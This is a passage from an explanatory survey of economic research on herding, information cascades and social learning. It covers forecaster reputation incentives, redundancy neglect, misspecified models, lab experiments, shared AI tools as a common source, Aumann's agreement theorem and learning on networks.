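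Once the market expects such shading, it can no longer treat the forecast as the forecaster's honest estimate. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium exists in which forecasts fully reveal the signals. In one equilibrium, forecasters in effect say only "high" or "low". If the public information and the signal each have a standard deviation of two percentage points, "high" means 3.1% and "low" means 0.9%. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.65 points, compared with 1.41 for honest forecasts and 2 with no private information. The forecasts are right on average, but a forecaster with a signal of 2.1% gives the same answer as one with a signal of 9%.

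Contests push forecasters in the opposite direction. In a contest with many forecasters, the prize goes to whoever comes closest, and winners with the same forecast share it. Most forecasts lie near the public expectation, so someone who wins with a forecast far from it shares the prize with fewer people. Moving slightly further out than the honest forecast lowers the chance of winning only a little, and the larger expected share of the prize more than makes up for this. In the example, the honest weight on the private signal is 0.5 and the contest weight is 0.62, so the forecaster reports 4.5%.

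| What the forecaster wants | Forecast after a signal of 6% | What an informed reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest error | 4% | The exact signal |
| To look well informed, when the market expects honesty | 3% | The exact signal, if the reader knows better than the market |
| To look well informed, when the market expects strategy | 3.1% | Only that the signal was above 2% |
| To win a contest | 4.5% | The exact signal |

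Exaggeration therefore need not destroy evidence, as long as readers know how much to correct for. Readers who take the forecasts literally will overestimate how much the forecasters disagree. Disagreement can even arise without private evidence. Suppose a hundred people with the same information share a prize of 100 among those who correctly name a seed as good or bad, and everyone knows that it is 95% likely to be good. If 95 say "good" and five say "bad", each can expect to win 1, and nobody has a reason to switch. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a similar result by Laster and colleagues (1999) for forecasters who have only public information. In a related model by Effinger and Polborn (2001), which Vives describes, a second expert always contradicts the first if being the only able expert is valuable enough.

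If the market could commit in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, forecasters would do best to report honestly instead of shading their forecasts. But an evaluator who wants to find the most able forecaster has a reason to look beyond the error and infer the forecaster's signal.

### What analysts and economic forecasters do

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) looked for reputational herding in the field in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, comparing analysts' forecasts of company earnings with what later happened to their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, even after controlling for accuracy, after bold forecasts that departed from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early and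 revised their forecasts more often.

Purely informational herding could explain part of this pattern, since new analysts may know less and be right to wait for others and rely on their views. But it does not explain why employers would punish boldness among equally accurate analysts. That result is the study's best evidence that reputation matters separately from information.

Employers may also favour departures from the consensus in one direction. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Such analysts have a reason to suppress bad news whether or not anyone else has reported it.

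Lamont (2002) found that older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, connect this to what forecasters know about their own ability. Those who are unsure of it have reason to stay close to the public expectation, while those who think they are good may exaggerate to show it, since better-informed people should differ more from that expectation. Better evidence alone would not explain Lamont's finding, because it should have made the older forecasters more accurate.

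A statistical test can distinguish forecasters who follow colleagues because those colleagues probably know something from forecasters who follow them to look good and shade their forecasts. An honest forecast makes the best use of everything the forecaster knows, including other people's forecasts, so its error should be unrelated to the forecast itself. High forecasts will tend to be too low if forecasters shade towards the public expectation, and too high if they exaggerate.

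Marinovic and colleagues applied this idea to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The number of forecasters rose from about 20 to more than 60 a year. Forecasts and their errors had a correlation of 0.41, which points to exaggeration. They estimate that forecasters gave their private signals a weight of 0.27 instead of the honest weight of 0.13. Their model allows for both motives, but the estimated role of reputation was too small to distinguish from zero.

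This is evidence against widespread shading in that survey, but it does not show that contests caused the exaggeration. Forecasters who were overconfident, or who started from different assumptions about the economy, could produce the same pattern. The 1,318 forecasts cover only 33 annual outcomes, so a few unusual years could affect the result more than the number of forecasts suggests. The test would also miss the equilibrium in which forecasters report only "high" or "low", because those forecasts are right on average even though they leave out much of the evidence.

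Results for financial analysts are mixed. Two 2006 studies cited by Marinovic and colleagues, one by Chen and Jiang and the other by Bernhardt and colleagues, found that analysts put too much weight on their own information. But Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus, which suggests that investors regard agreement as partly imitation. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those close to the consensus, the reverse of Lamont's result for economic forecasters. How much a reader should discount agreement or trust a dissenter seems to depend on the profession and its incentives.

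Anonymous surveys offer another possible comparison, since anonymous forecasters have no public reputation to protect. If fear of standing out makes forecasters report similar numbers, their anonymous forecasts should differ more. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters than in the *Business Week* survey, which names its forecasters. They are cautious about the reason, and suggest that the anonymous forecasters may have been exaggerating more. People in the industry also told them that forecasters often submit to anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for publication, in which case anonymity would not change what they report.

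## Wrong assumptions about how others form their views

In nearly all the models so far, people understand exactly how others reach their decisions. A *misspecified model* is a person's false assumption about how signals arise or how others reason. The most common such assumption in this literature is *redundancy neglect*, which means treating other people's views as independent when they partly come from the same sources.

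### Counting the first signal again and again

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies people who realise that others have private signals but forget that those others also learned from their predecessors. Suppose farmers each get a signal from their own plot and take turns announcing their exact beliefs, so that a rational listener could recover every signal. The second farmer correctly adds the first farmer's evidence to their own. The third treats the two announcements as independent evidence and so counts the first farmer's plot twice. The fourth counts it four times, once from the first announcement, once from the second and twice from the third. On the log-likelihood scale, the sixth farmer gives the six plots, from first to last, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, where a rational farmer would give each a weight of 1.

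The table shows six farmers with the second kind of plot, where the score equals the private belief. The seed is bad. The first two plots happen to score 0.7 and the next four score 0.3.

| Farmer | Plot score | Rational announcement | Naive announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 70% | 84.5% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 50% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 30% | 99.9% |
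| 6 | 0.3 | 15.5% | 99.9999% |

After four failures in a row, the naive farmers are more confident in the seed than before. A seventh farmer would doubt it only if their own plot did so badly that such a result occurs about once in 700 billion times. Even if the first plot alone had been misleading and the next five had all failed, the sixth farmer would still have been at 50%, because the first plot counts as much as the other five combined.

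Private beliefs here are unbounded and choices reveal beliefs exactly, and either condition would be enough for rational people to learn the truth. But in Eyster and Rabin's simulations with these plots, about 11% of the lines made up of naive people become certain of the wrong answer. Among naive people in tenth position, 11% are at least 95% confident in the wrong state, compared with 0.2% of rational people. Strong contrary evidence does turn up, but the weight of the early signals doubles at every step, faster than the contrary evidence grows. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, repaired a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty.

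Starting from even odds, a person who uses Bayes' rule correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, whatever the network or the signals. Rational herds therefore can't be both often wrong and very confident, but naive herds can, so watching others can do naive people harm. If a farmer's loss is the fourth power of the distance between the share of land sown and the ideal share, a farmer who knew nothing and sowed half would lose 1/16, while farmers late in a line of naive farmers lose about 1/9 on average. Even a steady supply of private evidence doesn't guarantee recovery. Eyster and Rabin prove that three naive people who take turns forever, each with a new signal every turn, may all become certain of the wrong answer, although each would have learned the truth alone.

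How much harm naive inference does depends on the network. If farmers hear only the previous announcement, naive and rational farmers behave identically, since that announcement contains every earlier signal exactly once. In general, a naive person counts a signal once for every chain of announcements through which it could have arrived, so hearing a second announcement causes overcounting, and more links to earlier announcements make it worse. Those links would not harm rational people. If scores are normally distributed and the averages for good and bad seeds are one standard deviation apart, naive farmers in a line who hear all earlier announcements end up certain of the wrong answer 19% of the time, compared with 15% if they hear only the last two and zero if they hear only the last one.

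### Misjudging how much others copy

*Informational Herding with Model Misspecification* (Bohren 2014), a working version of an article published in 2016, models people who know that others copy but misjudge how much. A share p of the population sees all earlier choices, and the rest have only their own signals. Those who see the choices can't tell the two groups apart, and they believe that the share is some other number, r. Bohren proves that there are two thresholds for r, one on each side of p. If r lies between the thresholds, the people who see earlier choices learn the truth. If r is below the lower threshold, they may become certain of either state, and if it is above the upper one, their beliefs never settle.

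Suppose half of farmers watch the others, and a plot correctly shows whether the seed is good or bad 70% of the time. Once all the watchers adopt the seed, the only farmers who reject it are those in the other half whose plots suggest it is bad. They make up 15% of all farmers if the seed is good and 35% if it is bad. How watchers interpret these shares depends on r.

| Share believed to watch others | Rejections expected if the seed is good | Rejections expected if the seed is bad | What happens |
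|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 63% | With a bad seed, 35% looks more like a good one, so a wrong herd can last |
| 50% | 15% | 35% | The watchers learn the truth |
| 90% | 3% | 7% | With a good seed, 15% looks like a bad one, so even a correct herd breaks up |

In this example, the thresholds are about 28% and 69%. The margin for error is wide, and wider below the true share than above it.

Bohren concludes from the lower threshold that the timing of public information can matter. Suppose parents are refusing a vaccine because of a false rumour that it causes autism. If they reason correctly, a public health campaign should eventually overturn the herd whenever it starts. If they mistake copied refusals for new evidence, each month of refusals makes them harder to persuade, so a health agency should publish information early and repeat it frequently.

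Whether overcounting permanently prevents learning depends on how fast it grows. Bohren contrasts Eyster and Rabin's model with one by Guarino and Jehiel (2013), in which people understand how choices relate to the truth on average but not how those choices relate to private signals. In the latter model, the excess weight on early signals grows only in proportion to time. No single signal keeps a fixed share of the total weight, so later evidence eventually outweighs the early signals, and people who can choose from a continuum of actions learn the truth.

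Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, turn the comparison in the table into a general test. They take a possible end point, such as everyone being certain that a bad seed is good, and calculate how often each choice would actually occur there. They then find which state, under people's own assumptions, would produce frequencies closer to the actual ones. They measure closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average amount by which the log probability of an observation is lower under the assumed frequencies than under the true ones. Beliefs near the end point can converge to it if the closer state is the one people are certain of there; otherwise, the evidence moves them away.

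This test is convenient because it needs checking only at points of certainty, however complicated the path of beliefs between them. It also applies to populations in which people make different kinds of mistakes. Two groups that see the same history may become certain of opposite answers, but proving this requires a further condition on whether their beliefs can drift apart. Unbiased people can end up just as wrong as biased people if they don't realise that others are biased.

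### When a small mistake matters

Bohren and Hauser also prove that people whose assumptions are nearly right still learn the truth. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. According to *Learning about informativeness* (2024), they found that even a small misjudgement of other people's preferences can severely disrupt the pooling of information. Bohren and Hauser trace the disagreement to an assumption of their own, that some choice is always more common in one state than in the other, at every possible belief, including certainty. (Frick and colleagues' result also holds in a setting with private actions and infinitely many states.)

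Bohren's farmers meet this condition because half of them never watch anyone. Adoption is always at least 20 percentage points more common with a good seed than with a bad one, however sure the watchers are, and an error of two points in the expected rate is too small to mask that difference.

Now suppose that everyone watches their neighbours and that farmers differ in taste, with thresholds for adopting spread evenly between 0 and 1. As farmers grow confident, the gap between the adoption rates they expect for a good seed and for a bad one shrinks towards zero. Suppose also that the seed is bad and that 2% of farmers adopt every new seed, but everyone believes instead that 2% reject every new seed. When the social belief that the seed is good has fallen to 1%, farmers expect 1.0% of their neighbours to adopt if it is bad and 1.7% if it is good. They see 3.0%, so their belief rises again.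 When the belief is 99%, they expect 96.3% if it is bad and 97.0% if it is good, but see 98.3% and grow surer that it is good. They can therefore never become certain that the seed is bad, and once chance carries their belief past about 95%, it tends to rise to certainty. In the long run they are sure to be convinced that the seed is good, whether or not it is. A smaller misjudgement would only delay this, though perhaps for a very long time.

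Arieli and colleagues, by contrast, found a small mistake that helps people learn. People in their model are *condescending*, which means they read their own signals correctly but underestimate how informative other people's are. Near-conclusive signals are rarer when the tail exponent is higher, so condescending people believe that others' signals have an exponent β higher than the true exponent α.

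The result follows from how fast doubt falls. After n identical choices, the remaining doubt, x, falls as n^(-1/β), because farmers update according to what they believe about one another. The next farmer breaks the herd only if their private evidence outweighs the evidence they infer from the herd's choices. With true exponent α, the chance of this is proportional to x^α if the herd is wrong and to x^(α + 1) if it is right. As before, a herd can last only if these chances have a finite sum. The table applies this to the second kind of plot, for which α is 1, and leaves out constant factors.

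| Believed exponent | Chance that a wrong herd breaks | Chance that a right herd breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | n^(-1.25) | n^(-2.5) | A wrong herd can last forever |
| 1 (correct) | n^(-1) | n^(-2) | Farmers learn, but the expected number of mistakes is infinite |
| 1.5 | n^(-0.67) | n^(-1.33) | Farmers learn, and the expected number of mistakes is finite |
| 2 | n^(-0.5) | n^(-1) | No herd lasts, and both choices continue forever |

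Arieli and colleagues prove that, for any α, learning is efficient if β exceeds α by less than 1 and fails if β is below α. Condescension makes each farmer slightly less accurate, but everyone later in the line learns from the extra dissent.

In this model, as in the example with tastes, choices carry less information as confidence grows, so small mistakes can decide the outcome. Misjudging tastes makes the same choices look like evidence for one particular state, while misjudging the quality of signals favors neither state and changes only how quickly people become confident. Because rational herds become confident too quickly for the good of the group, a mistake that slows them down helps the group.

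### Herding in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the standard experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. An experimenter picks one of two urns, and each participant privately sees one ball drawn from it. Participants take turns announcing which urn they think was picked, and are paid for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which they could rationally form.

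Participants followed cascades less often than the theory predicts, though. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that with six people in line and signals that were right two-thirds of the time, Anderson and Holt's participants went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own signal contradicted it. Six people are too few to show what happens after someone breaks a cascade. The paper's own experiments used lines of 20 and 40. In theory, a cascade should have formed and lasted in practically every one of the 322 sequences, but this happened in only 25. In the other 297, somebody broke the cascade. On average across treatments, 84% of the people who broke a cascade held a contrary signal, so a break was real evidence against it. When one cascade gave way to its opposite, the change was more often from wrong to right than the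 reverse.

Their explanation is that people make errors, but make serious errors less often than minor ones. People whose signals contradict the herd lose less by going against it than people whose signals agree with it, so they do it more often. Each choice therefore reveals a little about the person's signal, and in their model beliefs converge to the truth even with bounded signals.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and used participants' choices to work out when following others was the better decision. Most participants in those situations did not follow. The average participant abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

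*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) showed that this estimate was too harsh, because Weizsäcker had inferred the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, although the participants knew the true accuracy. The paper redid the analysis with the true values, on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The share of correct choices when following others was the better choice rose from 44% to 60%, and people earned 87% of what they could have earned in those situations. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. People switched to following others once their own signal was 61% likely to be wrong, which is odds of about 1.6 to one.

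The bias is therefore moderate, and it matters most early in a line of decision-makers. In the two-signal model with coin tosses, the third farmer with a failed plot disregards it when the probability that it is misleading is 56.7%. People who require 61% would mostly keep following their own plots in that position. They would lose little by doing so, and the fourth farmer would learn something from their choice.

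People also differ in how they weigh their own information. Arieli and colleagues cite Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) as evidence that sizeable groups give it too much weight and others too little. March and Ziegelmeyer (2009) show in *Behavioral Social Learning* that this variety can help a group learn. Someone who gives a 70% accurate signal three times its proper weight acts as if it were 92.7% accurate. If there is no limit to how heavily some people weigh their own signals, bounded private beliefs work like unbounded ones and the group can learn the truth, provided people know how common each weight is. If they know only how choices relate to the truth on average, most of this benefit disappears, and people sometimes become extremely confident of something false.

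### Do people count the same evidence twice?

Eyster and Rabin argue that people can give others too little weight and still neglect redundancy, because long-run outcomes depend more on how people weigh predecessors against one another than on how they weigh predecessors against themselves. The standard experiment is badly suited to detecting redundancy neglect, since rational and naive people make the same choices in it and differ only in how sure they are. Two of the regularities that March and Ziegelmeyer list in this research still hint at redundancy neglect. People grow more confident with each further choice in a cascade, and long cascades survive even when someone receives an unusually accurate contrary signal. Neither should happen if people realised that choices within a cascade contain no new evidence.

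Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, designed a direct test with 168 students that required no probability calculations. Each participant saw the number of heads minus the number of tails in their own 100 simulated coin flips. They then had to enter the sum of their own difference and those of everyone who had moved earlier. They could see the earlier participants' entries but not their coin-flip differences. A correct entry earned £24, and each unit of error reduced the payment by 25p.

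In half the sessions, participants moved one at a time, so the right method was to add one's own result to the previous entry. 75% did so. Most of the others added up too many entries, and their mistakes carried over into later entries, but participants still earned £18.25 on average, compared with £16.99 for entering only their own results.

In the other sessions, participants moved four at a time, which makes the right method less obvious. Each of the four second-round entries already includes all four first-round results, so adding up the second-round entries counts the first round four times. Someone in the third round has to subtract the first-round entries three times to correct for this. About 35% did so in the third round, and about 10% made the corresponding corrections from the fourth round on. In the last round, the correct answers were mostly 10 to 70 units from zero, while the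 average entry was more than 600 units from zero. By then participants were giving first-round results about 20 times their proper weight. They earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by ignoring everyone else.

One participant in the final round did all the adding and subtracting correctly but entered -2,046 when the answer was -2, the worst entry of that game. The method works only if everyone earlier has used it too, and the participant wrongly believed that the others reasoned well.

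Adding up coin flips is very different from judging a restaurant or a seed, and Eyster and colleagues say that redundancy could be easier or harder to notice in real settings. The contrast between their two treatments is still informative because the task was otherwise the same. People coped when the last entry contained everything they needed, but did badly when they had to work out how several entries overlapped.

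*Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (Foroughifar, 2021) found that people made more errors when information came from others' choices than when the same people received equivalent information in another form. Further treatments suggested that participants were often unsure how others behave, and so didn't know what to infer from their choices. This points to a difficulty specific to interpreting other people's choices, in addition to any trouble with probability.

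### When many people consult the same AI tool

Redundancy can arise without copying if people draw on the same source. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds a shared source to the two-signal model. Some people consult an AI tool that gives all its users the same answer, and the rest have independent signals. Nobody can see who used the tool, but everyone knows how many people use it and how accurate it is.

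Shared advice has two opposing effects, which Wang calls *echo-herding* and *echo-discount*. Suppose the tool and the plots are both 70% accurate, 80% of farmers use the tool, and undecided farmers follow their own information. The first two farmers then agree 85% of the time, compared with 58% if all had separate plots. If the seed is bad, the chance that both adopt it rises from 9% to 22%, so mistaken runs start more easily. But two adoptions now imply only a 73.6% chance that the seed is good, down from 84.5%, and a farmer who knows that both may rest on the same advice gives the run less weight.

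Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the tool is. If it is less accurate than an independent signal, its users soon follow the crowd and its answer is never revealed. Wrong cascades are then more common than without the tool whenever more than half of people use it. With fewer users, the outcome depends on the rule for ties. If undecided people toss a coin, a small share of users can make wrong cascades rarer, because the discount keeps independent people acting on their own signals for longer. If undecided people follow their own signals, any number of users makes wrong cascades more common.

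If the tool is much more accurate than any independent signal, the group ends up following the tool's answer, and the farmers' own plots contribute nothing. After the first adoption, all farmers with their own plots adopt, so even a very long run of adoptions contains little evidence. A user who got the opposite answer from the tool knows this and rejects. Only a user would do that, so the rejection reveals the tool's answer to everyone, and the rest follow it. The chance of a wrong cascade then equals the tool's error rate, however many people use it. If plots are 70% accurate, this happens once the tool is more than 84.5% accurate. With a 90% accurate tool, the group is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the tool under the same rule for ties.

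Between these cases, a better tool can make the group less accurate. In Wang's example with 70% accurate plots and one person in ten using the tool, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by three or four percentage points at certain levels of tool accuracy. The tool's accuracy then has to rise by another four or five points to bring that chance back down to where it was before the jump. The jumps occur because a slightly more accurate tool can change how many later choices it takes to lock the group into a cascade.

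All the group's advantages here depend on people discounting correctly. In the coin-flip experiment, most people failed to do so in the third round, even though the screen showed them who had moved when. A farmer who mistook the two adoptions above for independent evidence would be 84.5% confident, and would count each further user of the tool as another confirmation. Wang leaves for later work cases where people's sources partly overlap, as they do for AI risk forecasters who have read some of the same reports.

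## Repeated exchange: agreeing and being right

In most of the models so far, people choose only once. Members of an expert panel, however, can hear one another's views, revise their own and then hear the revised views. Rational people who keep doing this nearly always end up agreeing. Whether they are also right depends on how their evidence overlaps and on who can see whom.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

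Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the two have quite different evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

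To prove this, let P be the set of possibilities consistent with everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Ann's private information divides P into parts, and she knows which part contains the truth. If it is common knowledge that she gives the event a probability of 60%, she must give it 60% in every one of those parts. The event's probability within P is an average over the parts, so it is also 60%. The same argument applies to Ben, so his probability must be 60% too.

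Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge. In a version of Aumann's example, a seed belongs to one of four equally likely varieties, A, B, C and D, and only A and D are good. Ann can tell only whether the variety is one of A and B or one of C and D. Ben can tell only whether it is D. The variety is in fact A, so Ann thinks the seed is good with probability 1/2 and Ben with probability 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Ben thinks the variety may be C, in which case Ann could not rule out D and would not know Ben's probability, so the probabilities are not common knowledge.

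Ann and Ben come to agree if they keep telling each other their probabilities. When Ben announces 1/3, Ann knows that the variety isn't D. If it were C, she would now know that and drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben rules out C and moves to 1/2. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that this exchange always ends in agreement if each person's information can take only finitely many forms. They also constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting numbers for as many rounds as one likes before suddenly agreeing.

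Each person works out what the other must have seen, rather than splitting the difference. This can be hard. In another of Aumann's examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and so does someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. A listener who hears "2/3" doesn't know how much evidence it is based on, though further rounds would still bring two perfect reasoners to agreement.

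Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. They may have different priors, or each may suspect the other of systematic errors. Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't show that either person has ignored the other's evidence.

### Agreeing on a number the evidence doesn't support

People can agree too early. Suppose there are two trial plots, each 70% accurate, and Ann and Ben have each inspected one, picked at random. Each knows which plot they saw but not which the other saw. Both saw a good result, so both start out 70% confident. When Ann announces 70%, Ben learns that she also saw a good result, though possibly on the same plot, so he moves to 75.3%. Ann does the same when she hears his figure.

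They now agree on 75.3%, their agreement is common knowledge, and further announcements change nothing. But their pooled evidence supports 70% if they saw the same plot and 84.5% if they saw different plots. They could find out which figure is right by asking each other which plot they had inspected. The example adapts one with coin flips from an online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in a technical sense. If one plot were 70% accurate and the other 71%, the announced number would reveal which plot the speaker had seen, and the two would reach the pooled answer at once. But this relies on people stating their beliefs exactly. Someone who rounds to the nearest five percentage points would say 70% in either case.

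*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) gives an extreme example in which each person privately sees a fair coin toss, and the state is whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Everyone gives each state a probability of 50%, so they agree from the start and learn nothing from hearing each other's probabilities, even though their combined tosses would reveal the state.

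Both examples depend on evidence that is not independent given the state. Mossel and colleagues prove that when signals are independent given the state, people who reach common knowledge of their beliefs always agree on the probability that the pooled evidence supports, however they communicated. Let X be the agreed probability and Z the sum of everyone's private log-likelihood ratios, which determines the pooled probability. Ann's belief is X even after she accounts for her own signal, so among cases with the same X, her log-likelihood ratio is uncorrelated with the pooled probability. The same is true for everyone, so Z is also uncorrelated with the pooled probability in those cases. But the pooled probability always rises with Z, so Z cannot vary once X is given. X therefore determines Z, and with it the pooled probability.

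The chance that a large group agrees on the wrong choice then falls exponentially with its size. The guarantee is weaker if the private log-likelihood ratios are only uncorrelated given the state. In this case, for a thousand farmers whose plots each indicate the right choice 70% of the time, the paper's formula caps the chance of error at about 2%.

### Watching neighbours' choices

People who see only choices have less information. In 2003, Gale and Kariv introduced the standard model of repeated choice on a network. Each person gets one private signal at the start and no further evidence from outside. In every period, everyone makes the choice that looks more likely to be right, sees what their neighbours chose and updates their beliefs.

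Neighbours end up making the same choice, unless they are indifferent, because each can copy the other. Suppose Ann and Ben watch each other. In the long run, each must be right at least as often as the other, since each could copy the other, so they are right equally often. When they settle on different choices, Ann thinks her own is at least as likely to be right as Ben's. If she ever thought it strictly more likely, she would be right more often than he is overall. So whenever they differ, she must think the two choices are equally likely to be right.

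Mossel and colleagues prove that such ties cannot stop neighbours from agreeing if signals vary continuously. When signals take only a few values, exact ties can persist and people may fail to learn. The copying argument also works along a chain of links if another chain leads back to the start, so it covers any network in which everyone can observe everyone else, directly or indirectly.

In their survey *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010) observe that people in rational models tend strongly towards consensus, even when they fail to pool their information. They conclude that these models are a poor framework for explaining persistent disagreement.

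### A senate that everyone watches

People can agree on the wrong choice even when all their signals are independent. Mossel and colleagues imagine a senate of 100 people whose private signals are each right two-thirds of the time. The senators share their signals, and everyone else then sees which choice the senate favours. Outsiders have signals of the same quality, which are too weak to outweigh the senate's choice, so they all follow it. Everyone knows that they all agree, but adding more outsiders does not change the chance that they are all wrong.

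The chance that the senate settles on the wrong choice is only about 0.03% with 100 senators, but 21% with five. Even a five-member senate's choice is stronger evidence (3.8 to 1) than an outsider's own signal (2 to 1), so every outsider follows it. A million outsiders could together hold enough evidence to settle the question and never use it. A few influential early people could also mislead everyone after them in the one-shot models, but here people don't recover even though they can revise their choices forever.

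Unbounded private beliefs rule this out in a large population. Suppose that a farmer's own plot leaves only a 1% chance that the seed is good. Averaged over everything the farmer might later hear, their final belief must still be 1%, so it can reach 50% at most one time in fifty. If the seed is bad, a large population contains many such farmers, and all of them would have to change their minds for everyone to agree to adopt it. With the second kind of plot, whose score can be arbitrarily close to conclusive, Mossel and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 2% chance that 10,000 farmers agree to adopt a bad seed. This holds for any form of communication that ends with everyone's choice being common knowledge.

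### Links in both directions

With bounded beliefs, the shape of the network matters. Mossel and colleagues describe a "royal family" of five who all watch one another. The members of the public form a chain, and each watches the royals and his or her immediate neighbours in the chain. One royal watches one commoner, so a path of observation connects any two people, but very little information reaches the royals from the public. If signals are right two-thirds of the time, all five royals start out wrong with probability 1/243. When that happens, their choices outweigh a commoner's other information, so the whole public follows them and nobody ever switches.

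If every link ran both ways, the royals would see the first choices of everyone who watches them. Those choices reveal independent signals, so a person with a large audience would be well informed. Mossel and colleagues prove that when all links run both ways and signals vary continuously, the probability that everyone ends up right tends to one as the network grows. This holds even when signals are weak and private beliefs are bounded, which would prevent learning in a line of people who each see all earlier choices and choose only once.

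In *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012) explain the idea with an infinite grid where everyone has four neighbours and follows the same rule.

1. Everyone eventually settles on the same choice, so by some late period T, any given person has almost certainly settled.
2. Two people more than 2T links apart cannot have received any information from a common source by then. Given the state, their choices are independent.
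3. Yet their choices almost always match. If each adopts with probability x, they differ with probability 2x(1 - x). For them to differ at most 1% of the time, x must be within about half a percentage point of 0 or 1.
4. In each state, then, nearly everyone makes one particular choice. It can't be the same choice in both states, because people would then be right only half the time, and their own signals alone let them do better. It must therefore be the right choice in each.

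The people in this second paper also care about the future, so they might make a choice that looks wrong today in order to learn more tomorrow. Learning is then guaranteed if the network is *egalitarian*, which means that there is a limit on how many people anyone watches, and that watching is returned within a fixed number of steps. If Ann watches Ben, Ben must watch Ann, either directly or through a chain no longer than that number. The royal family breaks the second condition, because most commoners are far down the chain from the only commoner whom any royal watches.

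Mossel and colleagues' example of a "mad king" shows why the first rule is needed. All links run both ways, but a huge public is linked only to the king, who also learns from a small court and from a regent with a larger bureaucracy. The king threatens that if any member of the public adopts in the first two rounds, he will adopt forever, and they will then learn nothing more from his choices. They all reject, whatever their signals indicate, so their evidence never reaches him. People who cared only about the present would ignore the threat, act on their signals and learn the truth. Patience therefore does harm here, though Mossel and colleagues could not establish whether the king would ever have reason to carry out the threat.

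### Rational groupthink

These results describe a network's long-run outcome, but they don't establish how much a larger network speeds up learning when people see only each other's choices. Three further papers study the speed of learning in a model where everyone also receives a new private signal in every period. Each person would then learn the truth even alone, and their chance of error after t periods would be roughly e^(-rt), where r is the speed of learning. If n people shared their signals, they would learn n times as fast.

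In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) study a group in which everyone sees everyone's choices and makes whichever choice looks best at the time. They prove that the group's speed of learning stays below a fixed limit, however large the group is. With normally distributed signals, the limit is four times the speed of a person alone. Their formula for a group of n simplifies to 4n/(√n + 1)² times that speed.

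| Group size | Highest possible speed when people see choices (multiple of a lone person's) | Speed when people share signals (multiple of a lone person's) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10,000 |

The limit comes from the chance that everyone starts out wrong and stays wrong. Suppose the seed is good but every farmer has rejected it so far. Each farmer's own log-likelihood ratio in favour of the seed rises by an average of m per period, while the others' rejections add up as evidence against it. If this evidence grew faster than m, hardly any farmer would have enough private evidence to adopt even a good seed. Unanimous rejection would then be weak evidence against the seed, so the evidence could not have grown that fast. If it grew much more slowly than m, at least one farmer in a large group would almost certainly adopt a good seed, so unanimous rejection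 would be strong evidence against it. The two effects balance at a rate just below m, which for 100 farmers is 82% of m.

Therefore, when a wrong herd lasts, every farmer's own signals have almost certainly come to point strongly towards the truth, yet every farmer is right to disregard them given what the others have done. Harel and colleagues call this *rational groupthink*, though nobody in the model wants to conform or to look competent.

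The effect can begin almost immediately. Harel and colleagues also consider groups in which each person's signals get weaker as the group grows, so that all the signals from one period together always carry as much information as a single normal signal with a mean of 1 or -1 and a variance of 1. For any given number of periods, everyone in a large enough group almost certainly follows the first period's majority throughout. That majority is right about 79% of the time. If people shared their signals, they would be right 99.9% of the time after nine periods.

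### A speed limit for any network

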